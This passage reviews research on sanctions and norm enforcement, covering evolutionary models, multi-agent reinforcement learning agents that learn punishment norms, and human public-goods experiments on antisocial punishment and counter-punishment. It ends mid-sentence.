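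Players are less tempted to leave punishment to others when the punishment rule costs less to enforce. In *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games*, Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2025) simulated players on a grid who copy neighbours that earn more. Some punishers always imposed the same fine. Others doubled both the fine and what they paid to impose it, but only in groups where at least half the members contributed. Both types competed with cooperators who never paid to punish.

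When flexible punishers doubled the fine only in cooperative groups, defectors died out at fines 10 to 20 percent lower than when they escalated in mostly defecting groups. Doubling only in cooperative groups saves fees where defectors are too numerous to dislodge and concentrates punishment at the edges of cooperative clusters, where a defector is most likely to switch. Tang and colleagues' procedure also reduces spending on punishment where it isn't working. Neither rule helps if the fee for punishing is too high. Lee and colleagues found that when the return on contributions was low, both versions collapsed into defection once the fee passed about 0.7, for a contribution of 1.

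### Punishing those who don't punish

The group could also punish agents that leave the punishing to others. The political scientist Robert Axelrod called such a rule a metanorm and simulated it in 1986. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt the simulation and ran it for much longer.

Twenty agents take turns deciding whether to defect. An agent that defects gains 3 points, and each of the others loses 1. Each of the others has the same chance of seeing the defection, and that chance varies from one occasion to the next. An agent that sees it can give up 2 points to make the defector lose 9. Each agent has two traits: boldness, the highest chance of being seen at which it will still defect, and vengefulness, its probability of punishing a defection it sees. Successful agents leave more copies of themselves, with occasional mutations.

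Without a metanorm, vengeful agents lose points by punishing defectors while other agents avoid that loss, so vengefulness declines and bold agents come to dominate. Under the metanorm, each agent that notices another ignoring a defection may punish it, which takes 9 points from the agent that ignored the defection and 2 from the punisher. Axelrod ran this version five times for 100 generations each, and cooperation became established every time.

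Galan and Izquierdo ran Axelrod's model 1,000 times for up to a million generations. After 100 generations, the norm was nearly always in place, as Axelrod had reported, but in the long run it usually collapsed.

The collapse happens because the norm's success weakens the incentive to punish. At the cooperative equilibrium, agents defect only when the chance of being seen is below 4/169, or about 2.4 percent. An agent that ignores such a defection is just as unlikely to be noticed. In the model, it can expect to lose about 2.6 points to punishment by the others, barely more than the 2 points it would lose by punishing the defector. If boldness drops slightly further, ignoring defections becomes the better choice. While no one defects, vengefulness doesn't affect anyone's payoff, so it can drift downward until no one punishes a new defector.

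This also explains the odd result that the norm survived in almost every run when Galan and Izquierdo raised the gain from defecting from 3 points to 10. Agents then defected with a probability of up to 6.5 percent, and the expected loss from ignoring a defection rose to about 7 points. The more frequent defections kept agents punishing. Dasgupta and Musolesi's third-party punishers had a similar problem, because cooperation left them too few defectors to learn from.

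The metanorm also depends on generous assumptions. In a single round, an agent could in theory lose 3,078 points for failing to punish, compared with the 3 it could gain by defecting. When Galan and Izquierdo divided the fee and fine for punishing non-punishers by ten, the norm collapsed quickly. The model also uses one trait for both punishing defectors and punishing agents who ignore them. If the two could vary separately, agents could punish defectors but leave others to punish the non-punishers, which would be third-order free riding.

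### Paying in advance

If every agent has to contribute to a common enforcement fund before the game starts, those that don't are easier to identify. They are visible even when nobody defects, which is when a metanorm loses its effect. Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2011), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, compared this arrangement, called pool punishment, with peer punishment in a population whose members copy successful strategies.

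Whether peer punishment or pool punishment prevails depends on whether the punishment fund also punishes those who contribute to the public good but not to the fund. If it does, the population moves to pool punishment; otherwise, peer punishment takes over and cooperation is less stable. Traulsen and colleagues later found the same pattern in their experiment with people.

Players pay for this stability every round, even when everyone cooperates. If the four players in the public goods game each pay 1.25 tokens a round, together enough to cover one 5-token fee, full cooperation earns them 30.75 tokens each instead of 32. Among artificial agents, someone also has to hold the fund and carry out the punishments, which removes much of the independence from a central authority that makes peer punishment attractive.

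### Sharing the fee and getting started

Punishers can also agree to act only when there are enough of them. In the model from *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010), group members first give up a small amount of payoff to signal that they are willing to punish. They go ahead only if enough others have signalled too, and the total payoff they lose by punishing a defector falls as more of them join in.

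A lone punisher therefore loses little more than the cost of its signal. In the four-player game, three contributors who split the 5-token fee for a fine would pay 1.67 tokens each, and each would gain 8 tokens a round once the fourth player cooperated. Even if that player were a slow Q-learner that needed sixteen fines, each contributor would pay about 27 tokens, compared with 80 for a lone punisher, and would break even in the fourth round of cooperation.

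The arrangement relies on a link between what agents signal and what they do. Independent learners would have to learn both to send the signal and to act on it, and an agent that signals but leaves enforcement to the others is free riding again. If researchers build the link into the agents, it becomes another fixed rule, like Tang and colleagues' procedure.

Coordination also helps when punishers are rare. A few punishers among many defectors keep lowering their own payoffs without reducing defection. In a standard evolutionary model, their numbers can eventually grow by chance until punishment works, but Boyd and Mathew (2007) point out in *A Narrow Road to Cooperation* that this can take so long that the population spends most of its time without punishment or cooperation.

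In 2007, Christoph Hauert and colleagues proposed a different solution, which is to let agents opt out of the game. An agent that opts out neither contributes to the public good nor benefits from it, and earns a modest income alone. In the four-player example, this income might be 22 tokens, more than the 20 each player gets when everyone defects but less than the 32 each gets from full cooperation.

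If agents can leave, they do better by leaving a population of defectors, so defectors become rare. Contributors can then start to spread. So can punishers, because with few defectors to fine, they avoid the fees that would otherwise ruin them. Once punishers are common, returning defectors lose more to fines than they gain by defecting. In Sigmund and colleagues' model, too, peer and pool punishment emerge only if players can stay out.

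Opting out only works if agents have a tolerable alternative, and many artificial agents don't have one. In the apple world, an agent that stops harvesting earns nothing, and the agents that stay get the apples it leaves.

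## How agents learn which behaviour is punished

Rewarding agents for punishing others is useful only if they punish the same behaviour. If half of a group penalises anyone who plants red berries and the other half penalises anyone who plants green ones, a planter loses the same amount either way and learns nothing about which colour to choose. In some experiments the designer builds a shared rule about what to punish into the environment, and in others the agents have to work it out from one another's behaviour.

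### A taboo built into the environment

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, supplied the rule themselves. Eight agents gather berries on a shared map for 1,000 steps. The berries come in 24 colours and are worth 4 points each, but one colour is poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, any berry it eats is worth only 1 point. The agent has usually eaten many other berries by then, so it has trouble learning which one lowered the value of later berries. This is a credit assignment problem, the difficulty of tracing a reward or loss back to the action that caused it.

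An agent that hits another with a punishing beam loses 20 points, and the target loses 35. When an agent eats a taboo berry, the other agents see it change colour, but it can't see this mark itself. Whoever punishes a marked agent receives the 35 points that the target loses, and the mark disappears.

| Target | Punisher's points | Target's points | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | +15 | −35 | −20 |
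| Unmarked | −20 | −35 | −55 |

With these payoffs, an agent that fires without looking for a mark profits only if more than 57 percent of its targets are marked. A harmless taboo berry is worth 4 points, so eating it is not worthwhile if the chance of punishment exceeds 4/35, or about 11 percent.

The researchers trained separate populations under three conditions. With no rules, agents never became marked. Under the "important rule", the poisonous berry was taboo. Under the "silly rule", the poisonous berry and one harmless berry were both taboo, and the agents received no information about which taboo protected them.

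The fuller analysis from 2022, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* by Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, reports that populations without rules never learned to avoid the poison. Populations with either set of rules learned to avoid it, because punishment could follow the berry much sooner than the poison took effect. They also ended with a higher collective return, even after subtracting the points lost through punishing. A correct punishment takes 20 points from the group and a poisoned agent loses 3 points on every later berry, so a punishment produces a net gain if it keeps the poison from affecting at least seven berries.

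### Why a pointless taboo helped

Punishing an agent for breaking the second taboo, against eating a harmless berry, lowers the group's score by 20 points and prevents no poisoning. Even so, populations with this extra taboo earned more for part of the training than those with only the useful one. Köster and colleagues compared 15 populations of each kind over ten equal stretches of training. The extra taboo brought significantly higher returns only in the fourth, fifth and sixth stretches, and the differences in the fourth and fifth remained significant after a correction for making ten comparisons.

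Their explanation is based on the order in which the agents learned. The agents first stopped punishing unmarked agents, then became better at hitting marked ones. They began to avoid taboo berries only once punishment had become effective, and the number of punishments then fell. An agent that eats at random eats a taboo berry about once in 24 berries when one colour is taboo and about once in 12 when two are, so the second taboo gives punishers twice as much early practice. Chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whatever it ate, so this practice also improves enforcement of the useful taboo. Late in training, agents with two taboo colours on the map ate fewer taboo berries in total than agents with one.

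To check what individual agents had learned, the researchers placed copies of each in a room containing only a berry or a marked agent for up to 30 steps. Agents trained with both taboos punished the marked agent more readily and were better at avoiding the poisonous berry. This is fairly strong evidence, because nothing else in the room could have influenced them.

The link between early punishment and later avoidance is less certain. Among populations with one taboo, those that punished more in the first fifth of training tended to spend less time poisoned in the second fifth, with a correlation of −0.79. With two taboos, the correlation was −0.39 and not statistically significant.

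The extra taboo also seemed to make accurate punishment more stable. In the 2020 version, Köster and colleagues found that some populations with one taboo learned not to punish unmarked agents but later started punishing them again, while no population with two taboos did so. The gain in return tended to be larger when there were more kinds of berry or when the poison took longer to act, though it didn't rise steadily with either.

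### What the berry game leaves out

The berry game is not a social dilemma, because avoiding the poison is already in each agent's interest. An agent that eats it reduces only its own later income. Berries are also so plentiful that agents hardly compete for them, and Köster and colleagues describe the game as having "no common pool resource problem". The taboo gives an agent information that it failed to discover alone, whereas an agent that complies in a social dilemma gives up something it would rather have.

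The experiment therefore shows that punishment can help agents learn what is good for them, and that skill at punishing carries over from one rule to another. A pointless rule might also help a group protect a shared stock, since a punisher has to find and hit its target in either case, but the experiment doesn't show this. To protect the stock, the threat of punishment would also have to outweigh the gain from defecting.

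The learning also depends heavily on the environment, which identifies every violation without error and guarantees the punisher a net reward. Köster and colleagues compare this to medieval Iceland, where a "law speaker" could publicly declare acts unlawful and ordinary citizens carried out the penalties. They acknowledge that they supplied both the classification and a "hefty reward" for enforcing it, so the experiment can't explain how either would arise.

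### A public record of sanctions

Vinitsky and colleagues gave their agents no ready-made rule, so a behaviour counts as a violation only once the group has a pattern of punishing it. Agents learn this pattern from a public record of sanctions, without seeing one another's rewards or policies. The researchers think this would suit machines from competing companies, which may want to keep these private. People could add to the same record, for example by honking at self-driving cars.

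They call the setting a Markov game with public sanctions. A sanctioning opportunity arises whenever agent *i* is able to punish agent *j*, which in their games means that *j* is within range of *i*'s beam. Each opportunity adds an entry to the record:

$$(i,\;j,\;c,\;z).$$

Here *c* is the context, which is what agent *i* observed before it decided. The last item, *z*, is 1 if *i* fired at *j*, which counts as disapproval, and 0 if it didn't, which counts as approval. All agents receive the new entries, including those about encounters far outside their view.

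This is a crude way to measure approval. An agent may hold fire because it is busy eating, or fire because it wants the berries next to its target. Both cases enter the record as if they were deliberate judgements. Vinitsky and colleagues note a similar ambiguity in car horns, which drivers honk both to warn and to scold, but the overall pattern of honking still affects how people drive.

### The Classifier Norm Model

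Their agent design, the Classifier Norm Model, gives each agent two separate neural networks. One is its policy. The other is a classifier, written Ψ, that takes a context and outputs the probability that the group would punish the agent in view. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce its average error over *M* recorded opportunities,

$$L=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{(c,z)}\Big[-z\log\Psi(c)-(1-z)\log\big(1-\Psi(c)\big)\Big].$$

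This loss, called binary cross-entropy, is largest for confident mistakes. If the classifier outputs 0.9, the entry adds 0.11 to the sum when a punishment follows and 2.3 when none does.

Agents pass up most opportunities to punish, so a classifier could score well by always predicting no punishment. To prevent this, Vinitsky and colleagues sample 32 punishments and 1,024 non-punishments from each batch and average the loss over each group separately, which gives the two groups equal weight. As a result, the classifier's output tends to exceed 0.5 for any behaviour that agents punish more often than average, even if they seldom punish it.

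Suppose agents fire at 3 percent of the grey agents they meet and 1 percent of the red ones, and meet both colours equally often. An unbalanced classifier outputs 0.03 for grey and 0.01 for red. The balanced one outputs about 0.60 for grey and 0.33 for red, so it classifies grey agents as disapproved and red ones as approved.

This classification determines a pseudoreward Ω, which the agent receives on top of its reward from the game:

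$$\Omega=\begin{cases}+\alpha & \text{if the agent fires and }\Psi(c)\ge 0.5,\\ -\beta & \text{if the agent fires and }\Psi(c)<0.5,\\ 0 & \text{if the agent does not fire.}\end{cases}$$

In the main experiments, β was twice α, so an agent lost twice as much by punishing against the group's pattern as it gained by punishing in line with it. Like the bounties described earlier, α rewards agents for punishing, but this reward is internal to the agent and depends on whatever pattern the group has developed.

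Agents have to learn to comply with the pattern by being hit, because they have no built-in motive to do so. A first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. A second hit while the mark lasts removes the target for 25 steps and takes 10 points from it.

Partway through training, the researchers freeze the classifier by setting its learning rate to zero. According to their appendix, this happens at 100 million steps in one game and 50 million in the other. They do this to prevent catastrophic forgetting. When punishment succeeds in stopping free riding, for instance, the record no longer contains examples of agents being punished for it, and the network may lose what it learned. The policies keep learning after the freeze, so agents can still change how they enforce and comply, but they can no longer revise what counts as a violation.

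### Two games with more than one way to cooperate

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the model in two games where agents must do their share of the work and agree on which work to do. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents eat red, green and blue berries and can replant any site in a different colour. Each colour grows faster the more sites it occupies, so everyone benefits if the whole field has one colour. But planting takes time away from eating. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other half get 2 for green and 1 for any other.

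The second game, Clean Up with Startup Problem, adapts the Cleanup game described earlier. The water now contains two types of pollution. Apples grow well only if agents concentrate on removing one type, and cleaning both equally is no better than not cleaning at all.

In both games, an agent takes on the colour of its latest planting or cleaning and can turn grey after eating. Other agents can therefore recognise a free rider from its colour, and the classifier needs only a single image. This makes the rule much easier to learn than if violations left no visible trace.

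The researchers ran Allelopathic Harvest 20 times and Clean Up 10 times, and compared the results with those from the same learning method without the norm model. Average collective return, which includes losses from being punished but not the pseudoreward, was higher with the model in both games. In Allelopathic Harvest, the most common colour occupied more than half of the sites on average, and in Clean Up the agents reduced one type of pollution much more than the other. Outcomes varied a lot between runs.

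Agents with the norm model fired about as often as ordinary learners in Allelopathic Harvest and more often in Clean Up, so the improvement must have come from a change in when and at whom they fired. In Allelopathic Harvest, the norm model strengthened the teaching signal described earlier. When an agent stopped planting the dominant colour, either to free ride or to plant the second most common colour, its risk of being hit rose by more than it did among ordinary learners.

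They then changed one part of the model at a time, with ten runs of Clean Up for each change:

| Change | Collective return, including losses from punishment |
|---|---|
| Classifier never frozen | Rose sharply, then fell |
| Classifier trained only on sanctions the agent observed itself | Above ordinary learners, below the full model |
| α and β both set to 0.9 | Slightly below the full model, above ordinary learners |

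Private sanctions still helped, so agents don't strictly need a public record. But when sanctions are private, each agent learns from far fewer examples, so its classifier is probably less accurate. Equal pseudorewards weaken the model slightly, perhaps because β is then worth less than an apple. An agent could then gain by punishing against the group's pattern if doing so won it an extra apple.

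The fall in return without freezing may come from accidental punishment of cooperators or from catastrophic forgetting, and Vinitsky and colleagues couldn't establish which. Either way, the model is less independent than it first appears, because a designer has to choose when to freeze. The researchers chose the moment by first running the game without a freeze and watching when the classifier's accuracy passed 90 percent.

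### How a group settles on a rule that nobody prefers

The Classifier Norm Model amplifies small early differences in punishment, which Vinitsky and colleagues call a bandwagon effect. In the example above, agents fired at 3 percent of grey agents and 1 percent of red ones, perhaps by chance. Once the classifiers label grey as disapproved, every agent earns α by firing at grey agents and loses β by firing at red ones. The gap then widens, the classifiers become more confident and agents learn to avoid being grey.

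The same process can make any colour the standard. If agents happen to favour planting blue during early exploration and to hit those who don't, the group can end up enforcing blue planting.

The growth rule shows what this costs. The field has 384 sites, and each site produces a berry with a probability per step of 0.0000025 times the number of sites of its colour. In a field of one colour this comes to about 369 berries per 1,000 steps, compared with 123 in an equal mix. If the agents eat each berry as soon as it appears and share them equally, each agent earns the following per 1,000 steps:

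| Field | Agents that prefer red | Agents that prefer green |
|---|---|---|
| Equal mix | 10 | 10 |
| All red | 46 | 23 |
| All green | 23 | 46 |
| All blue | 23 | 23 |

No agent is better off in a blue field than in a red one, and half of them earn only half as much. Still, every agent earns more than twice as much in a blue field as in a mixed one. An agent gains nothing by leaving the blue equilibrium on its own, because a single red site in a blue field grows at 1/384 of the full rate and the others may punish the agent for planting it.

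Several runs ended with mostly blue fields. This is a mild example of what Boyd and Richerson argued, that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour. The group benefits from having a rule, but nothing in the model compares the chosen rule with better ones. Freezing the classifier probably makes a poor choice harder to correct. Vinitsky and colleagues accept that in some games their agents might learn only harmful or deeply unfair norms. They regard this as a strength in a model of human societies, where many norms are harmful, but it's a drawback when the method is used to make machines cooperate.

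### Two agents that punished everything

The bandwagon effect can also lead a group to punish every action, as happened with the two Coin Game agents described earlier, which used the Classifier Norm Model. Tang and colleagues found that the model didn't produce cooperation in the snow-clearing, stag-hunting or foraging games either.

The pseudoreward helps explain the Coin Game result. An agent receives α only for firing, so it does best if its classifier labels as much behaviour as possible as punishable. With two agents, the classifier learns the judgement of a "group" that contains only the agent and its partner. If both fire at almost every opportunity, the record contains hardly any examples of approval to correct their classifiers. In Vinitsky and colleagues' larger groups, more agents contributed to the record, and all of them could see from an agent's colour what it had been doing.

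It is hard to tell how far this failure reflects the method itself, because the result depends on how large the pseudoreward is compared with the value of a coin, and Tang and colleagues don't give the values they used. The success in Allelopathic Harvest and Clean Up also depended on tuning. Vinitsky and colleagues tried several sizes of pseudoreward in each game and settled on an α of 0.2 in the first and 1 in the second, where an apple is also worth 1.

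### Rules that attach to roles

Tang and colleagues cite *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) as the source for their norm model, but that study works quite differently. Its agents choose a role at each step, such as hunter or cleaner, and a shared table sets how much an agent in one role gives to or takes from a neighbour in another. A typical rule is that hunters ought to encourage cleaners. The agents have no classifier and do not choose whether to punish. Sanctions only move reward between agents, so they do not reduce the group's total reward.

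Each agent estimates the average payoff of every role and usually picks the best, so it learns what the group rewards and punishes simply by trying roles. The table changes by a slower process that imitates cultural evolution. A program alters the table at random and keeps the new version if it scores higher on

$$R-\lambda\lVert S\rVert_0,$$

where *R* is the average payoff in the group, ‖*S*‖<sub>0</sub> is the number of rules in the table and λ is a small penalty for each rule. The penalty favours simple systems of rules, which children and newcomers would presumably find easier to learn.

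In the settlement game, agents on a grid can forage, hunt, clean or serve as soldiers. Hunting earns a larger reward than foraging but works only if enough neighbours hunt too. Cleaning and soldiering earn no reward, but without them, waste and attacks can destroy the other agents' rewards. Without sanctions, all the agents became foragers.

When waste was the only threat, one of the evolved tables had only two rules. Hunters take 1.45 from each neighbouring forager and give 0.60 to each neighbouring cleaner. The first rule pushes agents from foraging into hunting. Under the second, a cleaner surrounded by eight hunters receives up to 4.8 per step for work that otherwise brings no reward.

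Yaman and colleagues also tested altruistic learners, which tried to maximise their neighbours' payoffs instead of their own. These learners did better than selfish learners without sanctions but worse than selfish learners with them. Selfish learners with evolved sanctions came closest to the best possible result.

The method was less reliable in a second game, where herders shared a pasture that never recovered once fully grazed. In two of the five versions, with the penalty for extra rules in place, only 4 and 7 of the 30 evolutionary runs found rules that kept the pasture productive.

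The evolved rules are useful because the program selects them for their effect on the whole group. The Classifier Norm Model has no such selection, so it can settle on blue berries. But this selection requires something that can measure the group's payoff, test thousands of possible rules and make every agent apply the best one. Yaman and colleagues justify the last requirement by assuming that a metanorm already punishes anyone who fails to enforce the rules.

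### Inferring rules from what others avoid

When a group follows its rules well, newcomers see few punishments to learn from. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, show that agents can also learn from compliance. If experienced agents keep walking past apples they could easily eat, a newcomer can infer that a rule forbids eating them.

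Their learner starts with a list of 68 possible norms and a low probability for each. It assumes that the others pursue their own rewards within whatever norms they share. After seeing an action *a* in state *s*, it updates the probability of each norm ν by Bayes' rule,

$$P_{t+1}(\nu)\;\propto\;P(a\mid s,\nu)\,P_t(\nu).$$

A learner assigns a higher probability to a norm when it sees an action that would be more likely if the norm existed. Suppose it starts at 5 percent and each action it sees is twice as likely with the norm as without it. Nine such actions raise the probability to 96 percent, above the 95 percent at which Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan count a norm as learned.

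They tested this in a combination of the harvest, cleaning and territory games, where three experienced agents followed up to five norms, including duties to clean the river and to pay the cleaner in apples. With all five in force, the learner had identified 83 percent of them on average after 300 steps, whereas learning from sanctions by trial and error takes millions of steps. The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian method, because its learner began with a list of possible norms and an accurate model of the world, and could see everything the others did.

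The learner also accepted many norms that nobody followed, and only 32 percent of those it accepted were real. Some false norms closely resembled real ones, such as a rule with a slightly different pollution threshold. Others came from coincidence. Cleaners kept the river fairly clean, so the learner never saw anyone move when pollution was above 55 percent, and it concluded that moving at such times was forbidden. Public sanctions could correct this kind of error by showing which actions the group punishes.

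Learners also struggle to infer a duty from compliance when the duty is hard to fulfil. The farmer often had to chase the cleaner to pay it, and the learner mistook failed attempts for the absence of a rule, so its confidence in that duty averaged only 40 percent. When new agents replaced experienced ones, prohibitions persisted with lifespans as short as 50 steps. Duties to act disappeared even with lifespans of 600 steps, partly because each duty applied to only one role, which gave newcomers fewer examples.

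Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also tested a group of three learners that started with no established norms. Each learner took the others' tentative attempts at compliance as evidence of real rules, and the group converged on a shared set, many of them pointless. No punishment was involved, so a group can adopt arbitrary rules without sanctions.

These agents comply because their designers gave them an internal penalty for breaking any norm they believe exists. A selfish agent could infer the same norms and ignore them. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan therefore separate a sanction's role as evidence that a norm exists from its role as a reason to follow the norm. Their learner needs sanctions only as evidence. An ordinary reinforcement learner that responds only to its own losses gets both the evidence and the reason from the same sanction, which is partly why it learns so slowly.

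### Learning from other agents' punishments

The more recent *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) gives greater weight to sanctions as evidence. It defines sanctions as words or actions that express approval or disapproval, whether or not they affect their target. An agent can learn a norm from gossip that someone else was criticised. In this account, a model uses memories of such events to predict how a situation continues, so it can classify behaviour without a separate classifier like the one Vinitsky and colleagues trained.

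A later version, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), contrasts this with standard reinforcement learning, where punishment is a number that enters the target's reward. In the theory, a sanction is language that changes what everyone who hears it is likely to do. One public rebuke could then teach a whole group, whereas the Q-learner in the earlier example had to be fined sixteen times itself. The theory is a better fit for agents that imitate what seems appropriate than for agents that maximise reward, which would still need to expect some loss before they complied.

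*NormGym* (2026) tests this kind of learning. A newcomer enters a grid world where an established community follows a hidden norm, such as which places agents may enter or when they may act. It has to complete its own task while inferring the norm from what the others do and whom they sanction. The norms are artificial, so a newcomer with a pretrained model is less likely to succeed by recalling familiar human customs. The newcomer can learn from sanctions on other agents without being penalised, but if it breaks the norm itself, it receives a public sanction and a penalty.

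## Punishment of cooperators, revenge and false accusations

Fining cooperators raises *q*, the chance that a cooperator has to pay, so it shrinks (*p* − *q*)*F* and can make defection profitable again even if every defector still gets fined. In the four-player game, a guaranteed fine of 15 tokens outweighs the 12 tokens a player gains by defecting. If contributors also lose 6 tokens to fines, defectors lose only 9 tokens more than contributors, and defection is profitable again. Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents punished cooperators before they had learned whom to punish, two norm-learning agents in the Coin Game punished everything, and some language models fine high contributors. People also punish cooperators, often on purpose.

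### The same game in sixteen cities

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the four-player public goods game described earlier with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. They chose students of similar age and class background to limit differences between cities that were due only to who took part. The students played in fixed groups, for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. The fine-to-fee ratio was 3, and nobody learned who had punished them.

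They count a fine as antisocial if the target gave at least as much as the punisher. This definition is a little broad, since it includes fines between two players who each gave 2 tokens.

People who gave less than the punisher received fairly similar fines everywhere. Antisocial punishment, by contrast, was rare in some cities, while in others participants fined equal and higher contributors as harshly as lower ones. These are the average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in the five cities with the least antisocial punishment and the five with the most:

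| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston (least) | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat (most) | 10.0 | 9.9 |

Across the 16 cities, the rank correlation between antisocial punishment and contributions in the punishment game was −0.90. Punishment raised contributions in 11 cities, though only weakly in some, and made no significant difference in the other five. Low contributors also responded less to fines where antisocial punishment was common. The deterrence condition may explain this, because a low contributor gains less by giving more if higher contributors are fined too.

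The pattern also holds among groups within the same city. One extra point of antisocial punishment on average went with contributions 1.3 tokens lower in the later rounds, while an extra point spent punishing free riders went with contributions only 0.5 tokens higher. Causation may run both ways, however, because cities where people gave little in the first round, before anyone had been fined, had more antisocial punishment later.

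Herrmann and colleagues compared these results with surveys asking how justified people consider tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. In countries where people condemned these acts more strongly, participants fined free riders more and cooperators less. Antisocial punishment was also lower where the rule of law was stronger, as measured by an index of confidence in the police, courts and contracts. Peer punishment therefore seems to work best alongside good formal institutions, so it may be a poor replacement for them. But the study covered only 15 countries (two of the cities are Swiss), so it's hard to separate the effects of civic norms and the rule of law from those of other differences between these societies.

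According to the review *Punishment*, a meta-analysis of 18 societies found that the possibility of punishment raised cooperation more in wealthy, high-trust societies. The meta-analysis also found signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published.

### Why people fine cooperators

Revenge is probably the main motive for punishing cooperators. Participants who had received more punishment in one round gave more in the next to people who had contributed as much as they had or more. The effect was clear in seven of the 16 cities and weaker in two others. Participants didn't know who had fined them, but they could reasonably guess that it was a high contributor.

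Another possible motive is competition, since a player who spends 1 token to remove 3 gains 2 tokens relative to the target, whatever the target contributed. People may also resent generous members for making them look bad, distrust strangers, or punish anyone who departs from what most of the group does. Some antisocial fines may be meant to raise contributions. A player who gave 10 tokens might fine someone who gave 12 in the hope that they will give 20. In most cities, the highest contributors received less antisocial punishment than those who gave only slightly more than the punisher, which fits this last explanation.

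Nicklisch and Wolff (2011) ran a public goods game with many possible punishment stages and found no antisocial punishment in the first one. They conclude that antisocial punishment in ordinary experiments is mostly retaliation in advance. A low contributor who expects a fine, and will have no later chance to respond, can only retaliate at the same time. Some evidence suggests a motive other than revenge. In the experiment reported in *Punishment as a Means of Competition*, the fines players received and the fines they imposed were not significantly correlated in any of four rounds, as one would expect if people were punishing to win.

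### When the target can hit back

Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, added a third stage in which players could fine those who had fined them. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups with no punishment.

The working-paper version, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (2004), reports three sessions with groups reshuffled every round. Players imposed 136 fines, and in a quarter of cases the target fined the punisher back. Just over half of these return fines used the same number of points as the original, and 13 percent used more. By the final round, average contributions were 3.1 tokens with punishment and counter-punishment, compared with 1.8 with neither. In a separate session where targets couldn't respond, they were 9.3 tokens with punishment and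 2.8 without.

Retaliation can make punishing unprofitable even when only one fine in four draws a fine in return. In the earlier example, a contributor pays 5 tokens to fine a defector 15 and gains 8 in the next round if the defector reforms. A one-in-four chance of receiving the same fine in return adds 3.75 tokens to the expected cost, bringing it to 8.75, more than the contributor gains in that round.

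The fear of starting a feud can therefore do more harm than feuds do. *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* (Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier experiment in which long exchanges of fines were rare because people avoided provoking them. When players could recognise one another from round to round, they became much less willing to punish, and cooperation declined. In another experiment it describes, some people used the extra stage to fine those who had failed to punish low contributors, which is the metanorm discussed earlier, but the opportunity for revenge still lowered cooperation overall.

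Group decisions don't seem to solve the problem. In *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games* (Kamei and Tabero, 2025), some participants discussed their decisions and made them in teams of three. When counter-punishment was possible, sanctions had modest effects for both teams and individuals.

### Punishers and their earnings

Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008), in *Winners Don't Punish*, studied 104 people playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs. After each round, there was a 75 percent chance of another. Cooperating meant paying 1 unit to give the partner 2 or 3, depending on the session, and defecting meant taking 1 unit from the partner. In half of the sessions, players could also punish, which cost 1 unit and took 4 from the partner. A player who punished could not also cooperate or defect in that round.

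| Benefit of cooperating | Cooperation without punishment | Cooperation with punishment | Share of moves that were punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 21.2% | 52.4% | 7.6% |
| 3 units | 43.0% | 59.7% | 5.8% |

Although punishment increased cooperation, it did not significantly change average earnings. The people who punished most also tended to earn least. In the sessions with the smaller benefit, the five highest earners never punished anyone. When a partner defected, high earners usually defected in return, while low earners were more likely to punish, so the high earners' restraint was not just a result of meeting nicer partners. Punishment seldom restored cooperation, and it sometimes led to mutual punishment.

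The payoffs make this result less surprising. A player gains 1 unit by defecting and loses 1 by punishing, so answering a defection with punishment immediately leaves the player 2 units worse off than defecting in return. To make up for this, punishment would have to change the partner's behaviour much more than defection does, in an interaction that lasts only four rounds on average.

*When Punishment Pays* objects that the experiment provides little evidence about larger groups, where punishment is useful because withholding cooperation would also hurt contributors. This is a good objection, and it limits the result to pairs.

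The result seems fairly robust within pairs. In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) tested whether it held when some players had more power to punish than others. Defectors were still most likely to start cooperating after their partner had cooperated. Punishment brought no additional benefit, and in some circumstances it made the partner more likely to defect and retaliate.

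### An evolutionary model in which anyone can punish

Many evolutionary models let only cooperators punish, and let them punish only defectors. Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games*, removed this restriction from a game where players can opt out. In the work of Hauert and colleagues, the ability to opt out helped punishers get started. Each player contributes, defects or becomes a "loner" with a modest fixed income, and can then punish any combination of cooperators, defectors and loners, including none. This gives 3 × 8 = 24 strategies instead of the usual four, and successful strategies spread through the population.

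Without punishment, the population cycles from cooperation to defection to opting out and back to cooperation. If only cooperators can punish, the cycle stops once they punish defectors, and cooperation lasts. But if everyone can punish, the cycle can just as easily stop at defection or opting out. Agents that opt out, called loners, prevent cooperation from returning when they punish cooperators, and defectors that punish loners keep loners from replacing them.

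Rand and Nowak averaged the results over 100,000 random combinations of payoffs:

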